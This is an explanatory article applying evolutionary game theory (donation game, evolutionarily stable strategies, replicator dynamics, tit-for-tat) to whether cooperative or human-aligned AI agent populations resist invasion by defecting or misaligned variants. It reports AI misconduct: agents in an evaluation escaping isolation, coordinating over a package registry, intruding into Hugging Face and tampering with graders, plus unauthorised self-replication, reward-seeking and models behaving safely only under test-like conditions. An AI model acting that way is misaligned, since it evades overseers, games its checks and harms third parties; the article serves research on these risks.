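# Can a population of cooperative AI agents resist invasion by defecting variants?

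## What does it mean for cooperative agents to resist invasion?

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours spread or die out in a population when each one's success depends on what others are doing. It comes from biology. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why the males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and found that such restraint can benefit the individual animal as well as the species. Social scientists later applied the method to customs and beliefs, since the mathematics doesn't require genes. In 2026 several researchers applied it to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision and often interact with other agents.

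People copy, modify and retire AI agents, so a population of agents that help one another, or that work for humans, may end up with a variant that does not. The population resists invasion if the variant dies out. If the variant multiplies instead, the cooperative agents may disappear even though they all kept behaving well. We assume for now that AI agents reproduce and compete as the theory requires, though whether they really do is a separate question.

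### The donation game

The donation game, a simplified version of the prisoner's dilemma, is enough to show most of the theory. Two agents meet, and each decides whether to give the other a benefit b at a cost c to itself, where b is larger than c. A *cooperator* gives the benefit, while a *defector* accepts whatever it gets and gives nothing. If b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each (3 − 1), and two defectors earn nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3.

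In a large population where agents meet at random and a share u of them defects, an agent's partner cooperates with probability 1 − u. An agent receives 3 whenever its partner cooperates, so a defector earns 3(1 − u) on average and a cooperator earns 3(1 − u) − 1. That is 2.7 against 1.7 with 10% defectors, and 0.3 against −0.7 with 90%. The gap is 1, the cost of helping, whatever the share of defectors. In a small population the gap is slightly wider, because a cooperator has one fewer cooperator among its possible partners than a defector has. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) gives the gap as c + b/(N − 1) for N agents, which is about 1.03 for 100 agents.

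These payoffs matter because they affect *fitness*, the rate at which a type multiplies. Animals multiply by having offspring, and AI agents multiply when developers copy them, customers deploy them or other agents imitate them. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, thought that game theory was in one respect easier to apply to animals than to people, because everything that happens to an animal can be measured by its effect on reproduction, while nobody knows how to put money and injury on one scale of human satisfaction. This advantage extends to AI agents only to the extent that an agent's payoffs determine how many copies of it there will be. Payoffs are added to a baseline rate of copying, so an agent that loses 1 still multiplies, but more slowly.

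Biologists call the type that makes up nearly all of a population the *resident*, and a rare new type the *mutant*. The mutant's *invasion fitness* is its growth rate while it is still rare, minus the residents' growth rate, and the mutant spreads if this is positive. (Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, uses the ratio of the two growth rates instead, so a mutant spreads if the ratio is above 1, which is an equivalent test.) Suppose the residents are unconditional cooperators and the mutant is a defector. Nearly every partner either of them meets is a cooperator, so the residents earn 2 and the mutant earns 3, which gives it an invasion fitness of 1, and it spreads. If the roles are reversed, a lone cooperator among defectors dies out because it earns −1 while the residents earn 0.

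To see what happens after the mutant stops being rare, one needs an equation of motion. The usual choice is the *replicator dynamics*, in which a type with share x grows in proportion to its lead over the population average:

dx/dt = x (f − f̄)

Here f is the type's own fitness and f̄ is the average over everyone. In the donation game the average payoff is 2(1 − u), so a defector's payoff exceeds the average by 3(1 − u) − 2(1 − u) = 1 − u. The share of defectors therefore obeys du/dt = u(1 − u), which gives an S-shaped curve. Starting from 1%, the defectors reach half the population after about 4.6 units of time and 99% after about 9.2. Over that time the average payoff falls from nearly 2 to nearly 0, even though defectors earn more than cooperators at every moment.

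Some versions of the equation divide the right-hand side by f̄, which changes the speed of the dynamics but not their direction. The equation also doesn't require literal copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes a learning rule that leads to the same dynamics. Each player picks another at random, compares payoffs, and, if the other did better, switches to its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Agents that revise their methods based on which peers succeed would behave roughly like this. The equation can't introduce a type that is absent, so it predicts that a population with no defectors will stay that way, but this prediction no longer holds once a single defector appears.

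### Maynard Smith and Price's two conditions

Maynard Smith and Price wanted a test that one could apply without following the whole process through time. Their answer was the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS: roughly, a strategy that no rare mutant can displace once nearly everyone uses it. Write E(I, J) for what strategy I earns against strategy J. Then I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, one of these holds:

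1. E(I, I) > E(J, I). The residents do better against residents than the mutant does.
2. E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J). The two tie against residents, but the residents do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself.

The first condition is enough to determine which strategy is stable in the game as it stands. Defection meets it because a defector earns 0 against another defector, while a cooperator would earn −1. Cooperation fails it because a cooperator earns 2 against another cooperator, while a defector would earn 3. Stability therefore doesn't imply a good outcome, since everyone in the stable population of defectors earns 0.

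With only these two types there are no ties, so the second condition never comes into play. It does once a third type arrives. Let a *conditional cooperator* be an agent that helps a partner only if the partner would help in return, and suppose for the moment that it can tell, for free and without error. The payoffs to the type on the left are now:

| | against a cooperator | against a defector | against a conditional cooperator |
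|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Defector | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A population of conditional cooperators repels defectors under the first condition, because residents earn 2 and a defector earns 0. But an unconditional cooperator in that population also earns 2, so the second condition applies. A conditional cooperator earns 2 against an unconditional one, and two unconditional cooperators earn 2 against each other. The payoffs tie again, so conditional cooperation is not an ESS.

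A tie can also favor the residents. A mutant that helps residents but refuses to help its own kind earns 2 among conditional cooperators too. But two such mutants earn 0 from each other, while a resident that meets one still earns 2, so the mutants fall behind once they are common enough to meet.

Defection is also no longer an ESS once conditional cooperators can appear. Among defectors, a conditional cooperator neither gives nor receives, so it earns 0, as the defectors do. But two conditional cooperators earn 2 each when they meet, while a defector earns 0 against a conditional cooperator. Defection therefore fails the second condition, and conditional cooperators can invade, although conditional cooperation isn't fully stable either.

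An ESS is a stricter standard than a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which no player can gain by switching strategies. All-defect and all-conditional-cooperator are both Nash equilibria in the table above, since a deviator does no better in either. A tie gives an individual player no reason to switch, but in a population it means that nothing holds the mutant back. If every deviator does strictly worse (a strict Nash equilibrium), the strategy is always an ESS, and every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, but the converses are not always true. Games with a finite number of players and strategies always have a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, but some, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no ESS.

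### Why a harmless mutant matters

A mutant that does exactly as well as the residents is a *neutral mutant*. Its numbers drift by chance, and selection does not pull them back. When there are no defectors, unconditional cooperators in a population of conditional cooperators are neutral, and they do no damage because they help everyone.

If the share of unconditional cooperators drifts up to y, a rare defector earns 3y on average, because it gets 3 from each unconditional cooperator it meets and nothing from the rest. Everyone else still earns 2, so the defector dies out when y is below 2/3 and spreads when y is above it. A population that would once have repelled defectors can therefore become open to invasion without any agent becoming less cooperative.

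The same problem arose in Maynard Smith and Price's original computer simulation of animal fights. Their "Retaliator" fights by the conventions unless its opponent escalates. Their "Mouse" never escalates and flees any opponent that does. Among Retaliators the two behave identically, and both average 29.0 points a contest. A third type, "Prober-Retaliator", occasionally attacks unprovoked. It averages only 26.9 against Retaliators but 56.7 against Mice, so it beats 29.0 once Mice exceed 7% of the population. From then on it replaces Retaliator as the main type. The paper calls Retaliator an ESS, but the tie with Mouse disqualifies it under the paper's own formal definition, one page later.

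*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) reports that simulated populations playing the donation game repeatedly with the same partners typically lose cooperation by drift. Agents that return like for like become too lenient, and defectors then invade.

### Three questions about stability

Whether a strategy is an ESS depends only on whether a rare mutant can spread against it, that is, on the sign of the mutant's invasion fitness. Someone responsible for a population of agents would want to know at least two other things.

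One measure of resistance is how large an invasion the population can absorb. Suppose conditional cooperators fail to recognise a defector half the time. A conditional cooperator then loses 0.5 on average when it meets a defector, and the defector gains 1.5. If a share u of the population defects and the rest are conditional cooperators, the conditional cooperators earn 2(1 − u) − 0.5u and the defectors earn 1.5(1 − u). When defectors are rare, they earn about 1.5 while conditional cooperators earn about 2, so the defectors die out. The two payoffs are equal at u = 1/2. This is the *tipping point*, below which defectors disappear and above which they take over. If conditional cooperators miss 60% of defectors, the tipping point drops to 25%. If they miss two-thirds, it reaches zero, and even a single defector can spread.

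A rare defector fails at both 50% and 60%, but only one of the two populations could survive an influx of two defectors for every three conditional cooperators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that, in a game like this one, a strategy is an ESS if and only if it can resist invaders up to some share of the population, which theorists call its invasion barrier. The proof gives no minimum size for that barrier. Maynard Smith noted in 1974 that a game may have more than one ESS, in which case where a population ends up depends on its starting mix.

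The other question is how long cooperation lasts when mutants keep coming. The tests so far involve releasing one small batch of mutants. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, a study of AI agents that trade with one another, argues that this is the right local test but a poor guide to the long run when the population is finite and mutation never stops. In a population of forty agents with a tipping point of 25%, ten simultaneous defectors are not enough to tip the population, but eleven are. Any one defector will probably fail. But if each agent has a small chance of changing type whenever someone copies or revises it, eventually there will be eleven defectors at once and the population will tip. This could happen within a week or take longer than anyone will run the system, depending on the population's size and mutation rate.

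The standard theory mostly assumes this problem away. Van Cleve notes that the link between an ESS and long-term evolution requires mutations to be rare enough that each new mutant dies out or settles before the next one appears. That assumption is often reasonable for genes but looks less safe for software agents whose instructions may change after every task.

### Two kinds of defection

So far, we have used "defector" to mean an agent that cheats other agents. People who worry about AI usually have a different failure in mind, where agents stop doing anything for humans. One of these failures may occur without the other.

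Here, a variant is *aligned* if it gives part of its output to humans, and *misaligned* if it keeps everything. The human share, h, is the fraction an aligned agent gives. Recent models make a similar distinction. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) compares variants that leave humans a share of resources with variants that leave them nothing, and assumes that each grows in proportion to what it keeps. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), an aligned agent spends some of its resources on a service to humans, while a "self-directed" one spends all of them on its own replication.

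In the donation game, when every agent cooperates with every other, each earns 2. Aligned residents with h = 1/2 hand over 1 and keep 1 for growth. A misaligned mutant also cooperates and earns 2, but it keeps all of it. Its invasion fitness is therefore 1, the same as that of a defector among unconditional cooperators, even though it never defects against another agent. With h = 1/10 the advantage falls to 0.2, and it remains positive for any h above zero.

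Conditional cooperators would not keep out the misaligned variant, because they turn away agents that don't help in return, and this variant does. To exclude it, they would need a different rule, based on how it treats humans, and different information to apply that rule. The reverse combination is also possible. An agent might exploit every other agent it meets and pass half the gains to its owner, which would make it an aligned defector in the terms used here.

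A real episode shows that agents can have one of the two properties without the other. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a capability evaluation in which roughly 1,200 agents each had a cybersecurity task and a computing environment meant to be isolated. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how the agents discovered a package registry that all of them could reach, turned it into a message board, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent investigators found that much of the activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. They also found refusals and restraint, and cases of agents helping others at no benefit to themselves. Those helpers were cooperators in the donation game's sense, but they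 helped during an operation that nobody at OpenAI had asked for. Brennan and colleagues point out that the observations don't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour, so the episode isn't evidence that selection produced either trait.

Either kind of variant can arise inside the population or come from outside. A variant arises inside when a developer retrains a model, or when an agent rewrites its own instructions and drops a line about sharing. Variants come from outside when another company's agents enter the same market, or when an attacker inserts some. The origin doesn't matter for the first of the three questions, because a rare variant has the same invasion fitness wherever it came from, but it does matter for the other two. Outsiders can arrive in large groups, and a group large enough to pass the tipping point takes over a population that would have resisted the same agents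 arriving one at a time. Changes from within tend to be smaller, unless one update reaches many agents at once, but they continue for as long as anyone keeps modifying the agents.

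## Do AI agents reproduce, mutate and compete as the theory requires?

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. The members of a population must differ, later members must resemble the earlier ones they derive from, and some variants must spread faster than others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions, and this claim is hard to dispute.

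Agents will vary because armies, corporations and individuals want different things from them. Inheritance only requires that each version somewhat resemble the last, which happens when a developer copies a model, trains a new model on an old one's output, or even starts from scratch with the same architecture and data. Agents spread at different rates because customers adopt some more than others and competitors imitate the ones that sell.

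The conditions are easy to meet, though. One of Hendrycks's illustrations is the web browser: Chrome spread at the expense of Internet Explorer, and Microsoft then built Explorer's successor on the technology underlying Chrome. This does not imply that browsers are selfish. If AI agents meet Lewontin's conditions, the equations of selection apply to them, but the conditions alone do not determine which traits will spread.

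The most general of those equations is the Price equation, named after the same George Price who wrote with Maynard Smith. It tracks the average of any trait in any population. Give each member a score s for the trait, and let ω be the factor by which that member's share of the population changes over one period. The average T then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

The covariance is the *selection* term, which is positive when members with more of the trait gain share. The second term, *transmission*, covers changes in the trait between a member and its successor. Suppose 10% of agents are misaligned (s = 1) and the rest are aligned (s = 0), and the misaligned agents double in number while the number of aligned agents stays the same. Selection raises the misaligned share by 8.2 percentage points, to 18.2%. If developers also retrain half of the misaligned agents into aligned ones, transmission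 lowers the share by 9.1 points, to 9.1%, which is below the initial 10%. Transmission may be the larger term for AI agents, whereas biologists can often ignore it because mutations are rare and have no preferred direction.

### What counts as a copy?

An AI agent has no single equivalent of a gene. Several things can pass from one agent to another, and each varies and spreads in its own way:

| What people or agents copy | How a variant arises | What determines its spread |
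|---|---|---|
| A model | Retraining, fine-tuning, merging with another model | Developers' releases and customers' choices |
| A prompt, memory file or list of principles | A person or the agent edits it | Whether it gets results and others reuse it |
| An idea | An agent invents or rewords it | How many agents read it and act on it |
| A behaviour within one model during training | The model tries different outputs | The reward |

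*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies a 2011 evolutionary model by Brennan and Lo to AI agents. Its unit of analysis is the *lineage*, which can be all the deployed instances of a model family or the successive versions of an agent's configuration. The instances in a lineage follow the same policy, so a thousand of them are a thousand copies of one type. In the paper's version of the model, every instance in a generation also faces the same circumstances, and if they all take an action that humans don't reward, the lineage leaves no copies. Counting running instances can therefore make a population look much larger and more varied than it is.

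Agents that run on the same model may still differ in their instructions. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) evolved prompts for agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Chassang's simulated economy, agents inherit a short list of written principles, which each agent revises between rounds.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to check for five properties before deciding that a system has become a lineage. Three resemble Lewontin's conditions: persistent prompts, memories or code; a way of changing them; and pressure that favours certain changes. The other two are the ability to start new instances autonomously and access to outside resources such as browsers and cloud computing. These two are useful because Lewontin's conditions don't distinguish an agent that people copy from one that copies itself.

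AI agents differ most from organisms in how they vary. Genetic mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful, whereas developers fine-tune models for a purpose and agents that rewrite their own instructions are usually trying to improve at something. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian selection among existing variants from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit what earlier ones learned, and from "agent-directed" evolution, in which agents decide where to spend their search effort. Agents might also take code from unrelated lineages. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria picking up resistance genes from other species, since a language model could predict which function it needs and find code that provides it.

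Inheritance can also go wrong in ways that have no close parallel in genetics. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on the teacher's output, even when that output has nothing to do with the trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports results for preferences for four shades of red. When the teacher preferred vermilion, the student eventually shifted more towards red and scarlet than towards vermilion. Such errors favour related traits, so they may push every copy in the same direction.

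### Selfish or domesticated?

Hendrycks also claims, more controversially, that selection will favour selfish AIs. He calls an agent selfish if it spreads at the expense of others, whatever it intends. By this definition, an AI that puts a person out of work is often selfish, so his term is broader than "misaligned" as we use it here.

Hendrycks argues mainly that agents with looser constraints have more options. An agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that an agent instructed "never break the law" can do, and more. It may seldom use the extra options, but it has an advantage whenever one of them is useful. He argues that companies under pressure from rivals will therefore adopt the less constrained agent, and will drop human review when review looks like a cost. He grants that this outcome depends on competition, which unprecedented coordination could in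 principle restrain.

More options lead to more copies only if the people doing the copying care about an agent's results and not much about how it got them. Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, doubt that people will choose this way. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection. But following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat being Darwinian as a matter of degree, and they argue that a process becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it from above. They argue that developers can select AIs for docility, as breeders do when domesticating animals, so even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish ones. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision could be a grave danger.

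In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). According to the abstract on The Living Library, humans set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction in "breeder" scenarios. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra, a program in which pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time, is a standard example of an ecosystem. Parasites appeared in Tierra, and then parasites of those parasites, though nobody had selected for either.

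Müller and his co-authors think that domestication is less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich suppose. Animal breeders selected for traits such as milk yield, which did not make the animals harder to control. AI developers select for intelligence, and HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* warns that this makes an AI better able to deceive people and escape. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. We find this comparison weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with a browser and a cloud account can do much more.

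Müller and his co-authors also disagree with Boudry about who the breeders are. They say that because anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, the process looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that crops and dogs also came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders, and that breeders with different aims make it less likely that every AI will turn out selfish. That seems right, but a single breeder is enough to start an invasion. If a criminal breeds agents to evade detection, those agents are a misaligned variant whether we blame the criminal or evolution, and what matters for the theory is how fast they multiply.

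Both sides treat the domestication analogy as more settled than it is. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) rejects the common view that domestic species are simply those under human control. An essay at Human Progress applies the narrower test of who controls reproduction and counts house cats as only partly domesticated. By that test, a model with public weights may also be only partly domesticated.

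In July 2026, PNAS published *Domesticated, not feral*, a commentary condensed from Boudry's essay, along with a response. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is probably true, but notes that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia without knowing any genetics. However, a developer's mistake can spread much further than a breeder's misjudgement of one dog, because the developer may release millions of copies of the model.

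By this point the two sides disagree mainly about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other machines, but they grant that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution" and that breeder-like control lowers the risk. Boudry finds it plausible that some AIs will go feral eventually. He agrees that an imperfect attempt to wipe them out would select for those best at surviving it, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe.

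### What training selects for

If domestication is to keep AIs aligned, developers have to get the traits they select for without getting too many others. Research on reinforcement learning now tests directly whether they can. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The possible outputs are the population, and the grader is the breeder. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sets out how the replicator dynamics, equations that describe selection in evolutionary theory, emerge from the learning update as its steps shrink towards zero. Adding a term that keeps the outputs varied has the same effect as adding mutation.

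Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation for this process. It implies that a trait the reward ignores will still spread if the outputs that have it tend to score well. To test this, they trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint about what "another person" had suggested, and they rewarded only correct answers, whether or not these agreed with the hint. They varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90%. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The Price equation closely tracked the change in this trait throughout.

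The experimenters had complete control over copying here, yet their selection still produced deference, which they had never rewarded. Soubki and colleagues quote Darwin's similar warning about domestic animals, that someone who selects for one peculiarity will almost certainly modify others unintentionally. The equation also shows that selection can't amplify a trait that no output has, so what a model does before training matters as well as what the grader rewards.

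*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. A trick that exploits one coding exercise is rewarded only on that exercise, whereas working out what the grader rewards may help on every task. *Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which sufficiently diverse training made reward-seeking dominate even when it was very unlikely at the start.

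The evidence that training makes large models seek reward is mixed. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run and taught each one that its grader favored one thing while users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader favored. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The effect may depend on the model or the details of the training run.

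Developers can also breed for good traits with some success. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI by rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training did not cover, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This supports Boudry and Friederich, although benchmarks can measure only visible behaviour. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes models that learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only in situations that resembled tests, while their ordinary scores held steady or rose.

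In most such training, outputs compete for a grader's approval and agents don't interact with one another, so it isn't the game described in the previous section. Selection during training is a source of mutants for a population of agents. It affects which variants developers release and how often those variants are misaligned. Whether a misaligned variant then spreads depends on what happens after release.

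### Ideas that pass between agents

The Hugging Face intrusion shows that behaviour can spread during an evaluation without anyone copying an agent. Chassang notes that the official reports don't suggest that the agents used their resources to copy themselves. He thinks the accounts fit better with what Richard Dawkins called memes, ideas that replicate by passing from mind to mind. On this reading, the message board gave deviant agents an audience, and their visible successes helped persuade others to join.

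The agents may have been unusually easy to persuade. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that OpenAI had loosened some of the models' normal restrictions to see what they were capable of. But the route doesn't depend on loosened restrictions. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how one instance might acquire an ambitious goal, perhaps by chance, and pass it to other instances through shared context or persistent memory, so the goal might need to arise only once.

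An idea spreads when its holders win converts faster than they abandon it. If agents adopt whatever they see working, the spread of ideas follows the replicator dynamics, and the theory applies with ideas in place of agents. If they adopt whatever is most persuasive or most often repeated, an idea can spread even while making its holders worse off. Retiring the agents that hold an idea may not remove it, since a new agent can read the old messages. Breeders can control every copy of a model without controlling what the copies tell one another. Most of the theory nonetheless models the copying of whole agents. Chassang does so because including the spread of ideas would make the analysis more complex.

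### What survives when humans do the copying

The test for invasion is the same in breeder and ecosystem scenarios, but the source of fitness differs. Mohseni, Chassang, and Lo and Zhao all model agents that grow by using resources they don't give to humans. This suits an ecosystem. In a breeder scenario, however, a customer may copy an agent precisely because it gives a lot.

Suppose again that each agent produces 2, and that aligned agents give half to humans while misaligned agents give nothing. Let q be the weight of human choice in copying, so that an agent's fitness is (1 − q) times what it keeps plus q times what it delivers. An aligned agent keeps 1 and delivers 1, so its fitness is 1 for any q. A misaligned agent has fitness 2(1 − q), so it spreads when q is below 1/2 and dies out when q is above 1/2. The threshold is the same for any share h that aligned agents give to humans, because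 the misaligned variant's fitness advantage is 2h(1 − 2q).

This calculation assumes that people can see what they receive. If a misaligned agent appears to deliver half as much as an aligned one, human choice needs a weight above 2/3 to keep it out. If people can't tell the two apart, no weight is enough. Domestication therefore affects whether misaligned agents can invade only to the extent that humans both control the copying and observe the trait.

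Directed variation weakens other conclusions. Conditional cooperators can lose their defences by drift when there are no defectors, but a developer who regularly tests whether agents refuse to help defectors can restore that ability before defectors appear. A developer can also move a population across a tipping point towards cooperation. If conditional cooperators miss half of all defectors, so that the tipping point is at 50%, a developer can retrain slightly more than half of a population of defectors as conditional cooperators, and selection will convert the rest. A population would have great difficulty reaching that tipping point through rare, separate mutations.

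But changes that tend in one direction can also do damage that an ESS test doesn't detect. Suppose misaligned agents are copied no more often than aligned ones, but in each period self-revision makes 1% of aligned agents misaligned and retraining corrects 9% of misaligned ones. The population settles at 10% misaligned, because at that point the agents becoming misaligned and the agents being corrected each make up 0.9% of the population per period.

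Domestication favors service to humans more than it favors cooperation among agents. An owner who breeds agents for profit may prefer an aligned defector, which serves its owner but takes benefits from other owners' agents and gives nothing back. If several owners choose this way, the donation game applies almost unchanged, except that people do the copying. Cooperative agents then survive only if the way agents interact makes defection unprofitable.

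## Can agents that return cooperation and defection in kind keep defectors out?

Conditional cooperators repel defectors in the donation game, but only because we assumed they can tell cooperators from defectors. In practice, an agent has to learn which kind its partner is, either from its own dealings with that partner or from what others report.

### Tit-for-tat

Suppose two agents play the donation game repeatedly, and after each round they play another with probability w. They play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, which is ten when w = 0.9. An agent that plays *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton made the strategy famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981).

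With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the average payoffs over a whole series of rounds, to the type on the left, are:

| | against tit-for-tat | against a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | −1 |
| Permanent defector | 3 | 0 |

Two tit-for-tat agents earn 2 in each of ten rounds. A permanent defector gets 3 from a tit-for-tat agent in the first round and nothing afterwards, and the tit-for-tat agent loses 1 once. In general, tit-for-tat earns (b − c)/(1 − w) against itself and a defector earns b against it. Tit-for-tat therefore resists permanent defection if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to

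w > c/b

With these numbers w must exceed 1/3, so even an average of slightly more than one and a half rounds is enough.

A shorter argument gives the same condition and also covers agents that defect only occasionally. An agent that cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner gives up c and gets b back in the next round, if there is one. Each act of cooperation is therefore worth wb − c on average, or 1.7 here, and a defection in any round loses that amount.

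Tit-for-tat can also take over a population when it starts as a small minority. If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, the tit-for-tat agents earn 20x − (1 − x) and the defectors earn 3x. Tit-for-tat earns more once x exceeds 1/18, or about 5.6%. It can therefore withstand an invasion until defectors make up about 94% of the population, far more than conditional cooperators could withstand when they had one round and missed half the defectors. Below 1/18, tit-for-tat agents meet each other too rarely to make up for what they lose to defectors. In a finite population, chance may still raise their share above the threshold, and the one-third rule gives a condition for selection to favor their takeover.

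Axelrod found tit-for-tat through computer tournaments, a format researchers now also use for strategies written by language models. As *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts, he asked game theorists for programs and had the programs all play one another for 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat won that tournament and a second one. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the first tournament and concluded that its success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion for winning and the payoffs. Winning a tournament is also weak evidence of stability, because the entrants are fixed, whereas a population keeps producing new strategies.

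### Invasion in two steps

Tit-for-tat is not an ESS, for the same reason that conditional cooperation is not. Unconditional cooperators earn 20 in a tit-for-tat population, the same as the residents, so they can spread by random drift. A defector earns 30 against each unconditional cooperator and 3 against each tit-for-tat agent. If a share y of the population cooperates unconditionally, a rare defector earns 3 + 27y on average, which exceeds the 20 that the others earn once y passes 17/27, or about 63%.

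Defectors then spread, but they don't necessarily win. Suppose that at some point 60% of agents cooperate unconditionally, 30% play tit-for-tat and 10% defect. The defectors earn 18.9, the tit-for-tat agents 17.9 and the unconditional cooperators 17.0, while the average is about 17.5. Defectors and tit-for-tat agents both gain share at the expense of the unconditional cooperators. Write z for the share of defectors. Under the replicator dynamics, the share x of tit-for-tat then obeys

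dx/dt = xz(18x − 1)

so it rises whenever there are any defectors and x is above 1/18. The defectors use up the agents they can exploit, are left facing tit-for-tat, and die out. Cooperation collapses for good only if tit-for-tat has already drifted below 1/18 when the defectors arrive. Drift in a finite population will do this sooner or later, since a single neutral mutant has a chance of 1/N of eventually replacing all N agents.

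The economist Matthijs van Veelen calls this an *indirect invasion*, in which a neutral mutant spreads by chance and opens the way for another that could not have invaded on its own. Indirect invasion can also bring cooperation into a population of defectors. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* starts from permanent defectors and adds "suspicious tit-for-tat", which defects in the first round and copies its partner afterwards. Among defectors this mutant always defects, so it is neutral. If it takes over, an agent that cooperates in the first two rounds before copying its partner can invade. With the payoffs used here, the newcomer loses 1 in the first round against a resident and earns 2 in each later round, for a total of 17, while the residents earn nothing from one another.

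No pure strategy, meaning one that doesn't randomise, can close the gap left by tit-for-tat, as Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*. The result requires a high enough chance of another round and assumes that agents never make mistakes. It also depends on there being more than one kind of mutant, as *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) notes.

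The variety of mutants matters, as "tit-for-two-tats" shows. This strategy retaliates only after two defections in a row, and it ties with tit-for-tat as long as everyone cooperates. It displaces tit-for-tat if mutation keeps a few suspicious tit-for-tat agents, which open by defecting, in the population. When tit-for-tat meets one of these agents, the two take turns defecting, and tit-for-tat earns only about 8.9. Tit-for-two-tats doesn't retaliate against the opening defection and earns 17. But it is easy to exploit, since an agent that defects in every other round earns about 25 from it, while tit-for-two-tats agents earn 20 from each other.

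*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) extended the negative result from single strategies to finite mixtures of them. If another round is likely enough, every equilibrium in the repeated game has an indirect path out. In equilibria with cooperation, this is because agents cooperate to avoid punishment, so nobody ever has to punish. An agent that has lost the ability to punish then does just as well as the rest. A developer who accidentally trained this ability out of an agent would see no change in its results as long as all its partners cooperated.

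More intelligent agents face the same problem, because the theorem applies to strategies of any complexity. *No Strategy Can Win* checked the theorem with simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 agents, whose strategies were small programs that mutation could lengthen without limit. Each payoff was 1 higher than in the donation game used here, and w was 0.75. Cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed.

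It is less clear how much of the time such a population cooperates. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012) also used an unlimited set of strategies and found that defection was substantially more frequent than cooperation. Nowak restricted agents to remembering one or two rounds and found that populations of 1,000 with a fairly high mutation rate cooperated nearly all the time.

### What mistakes do

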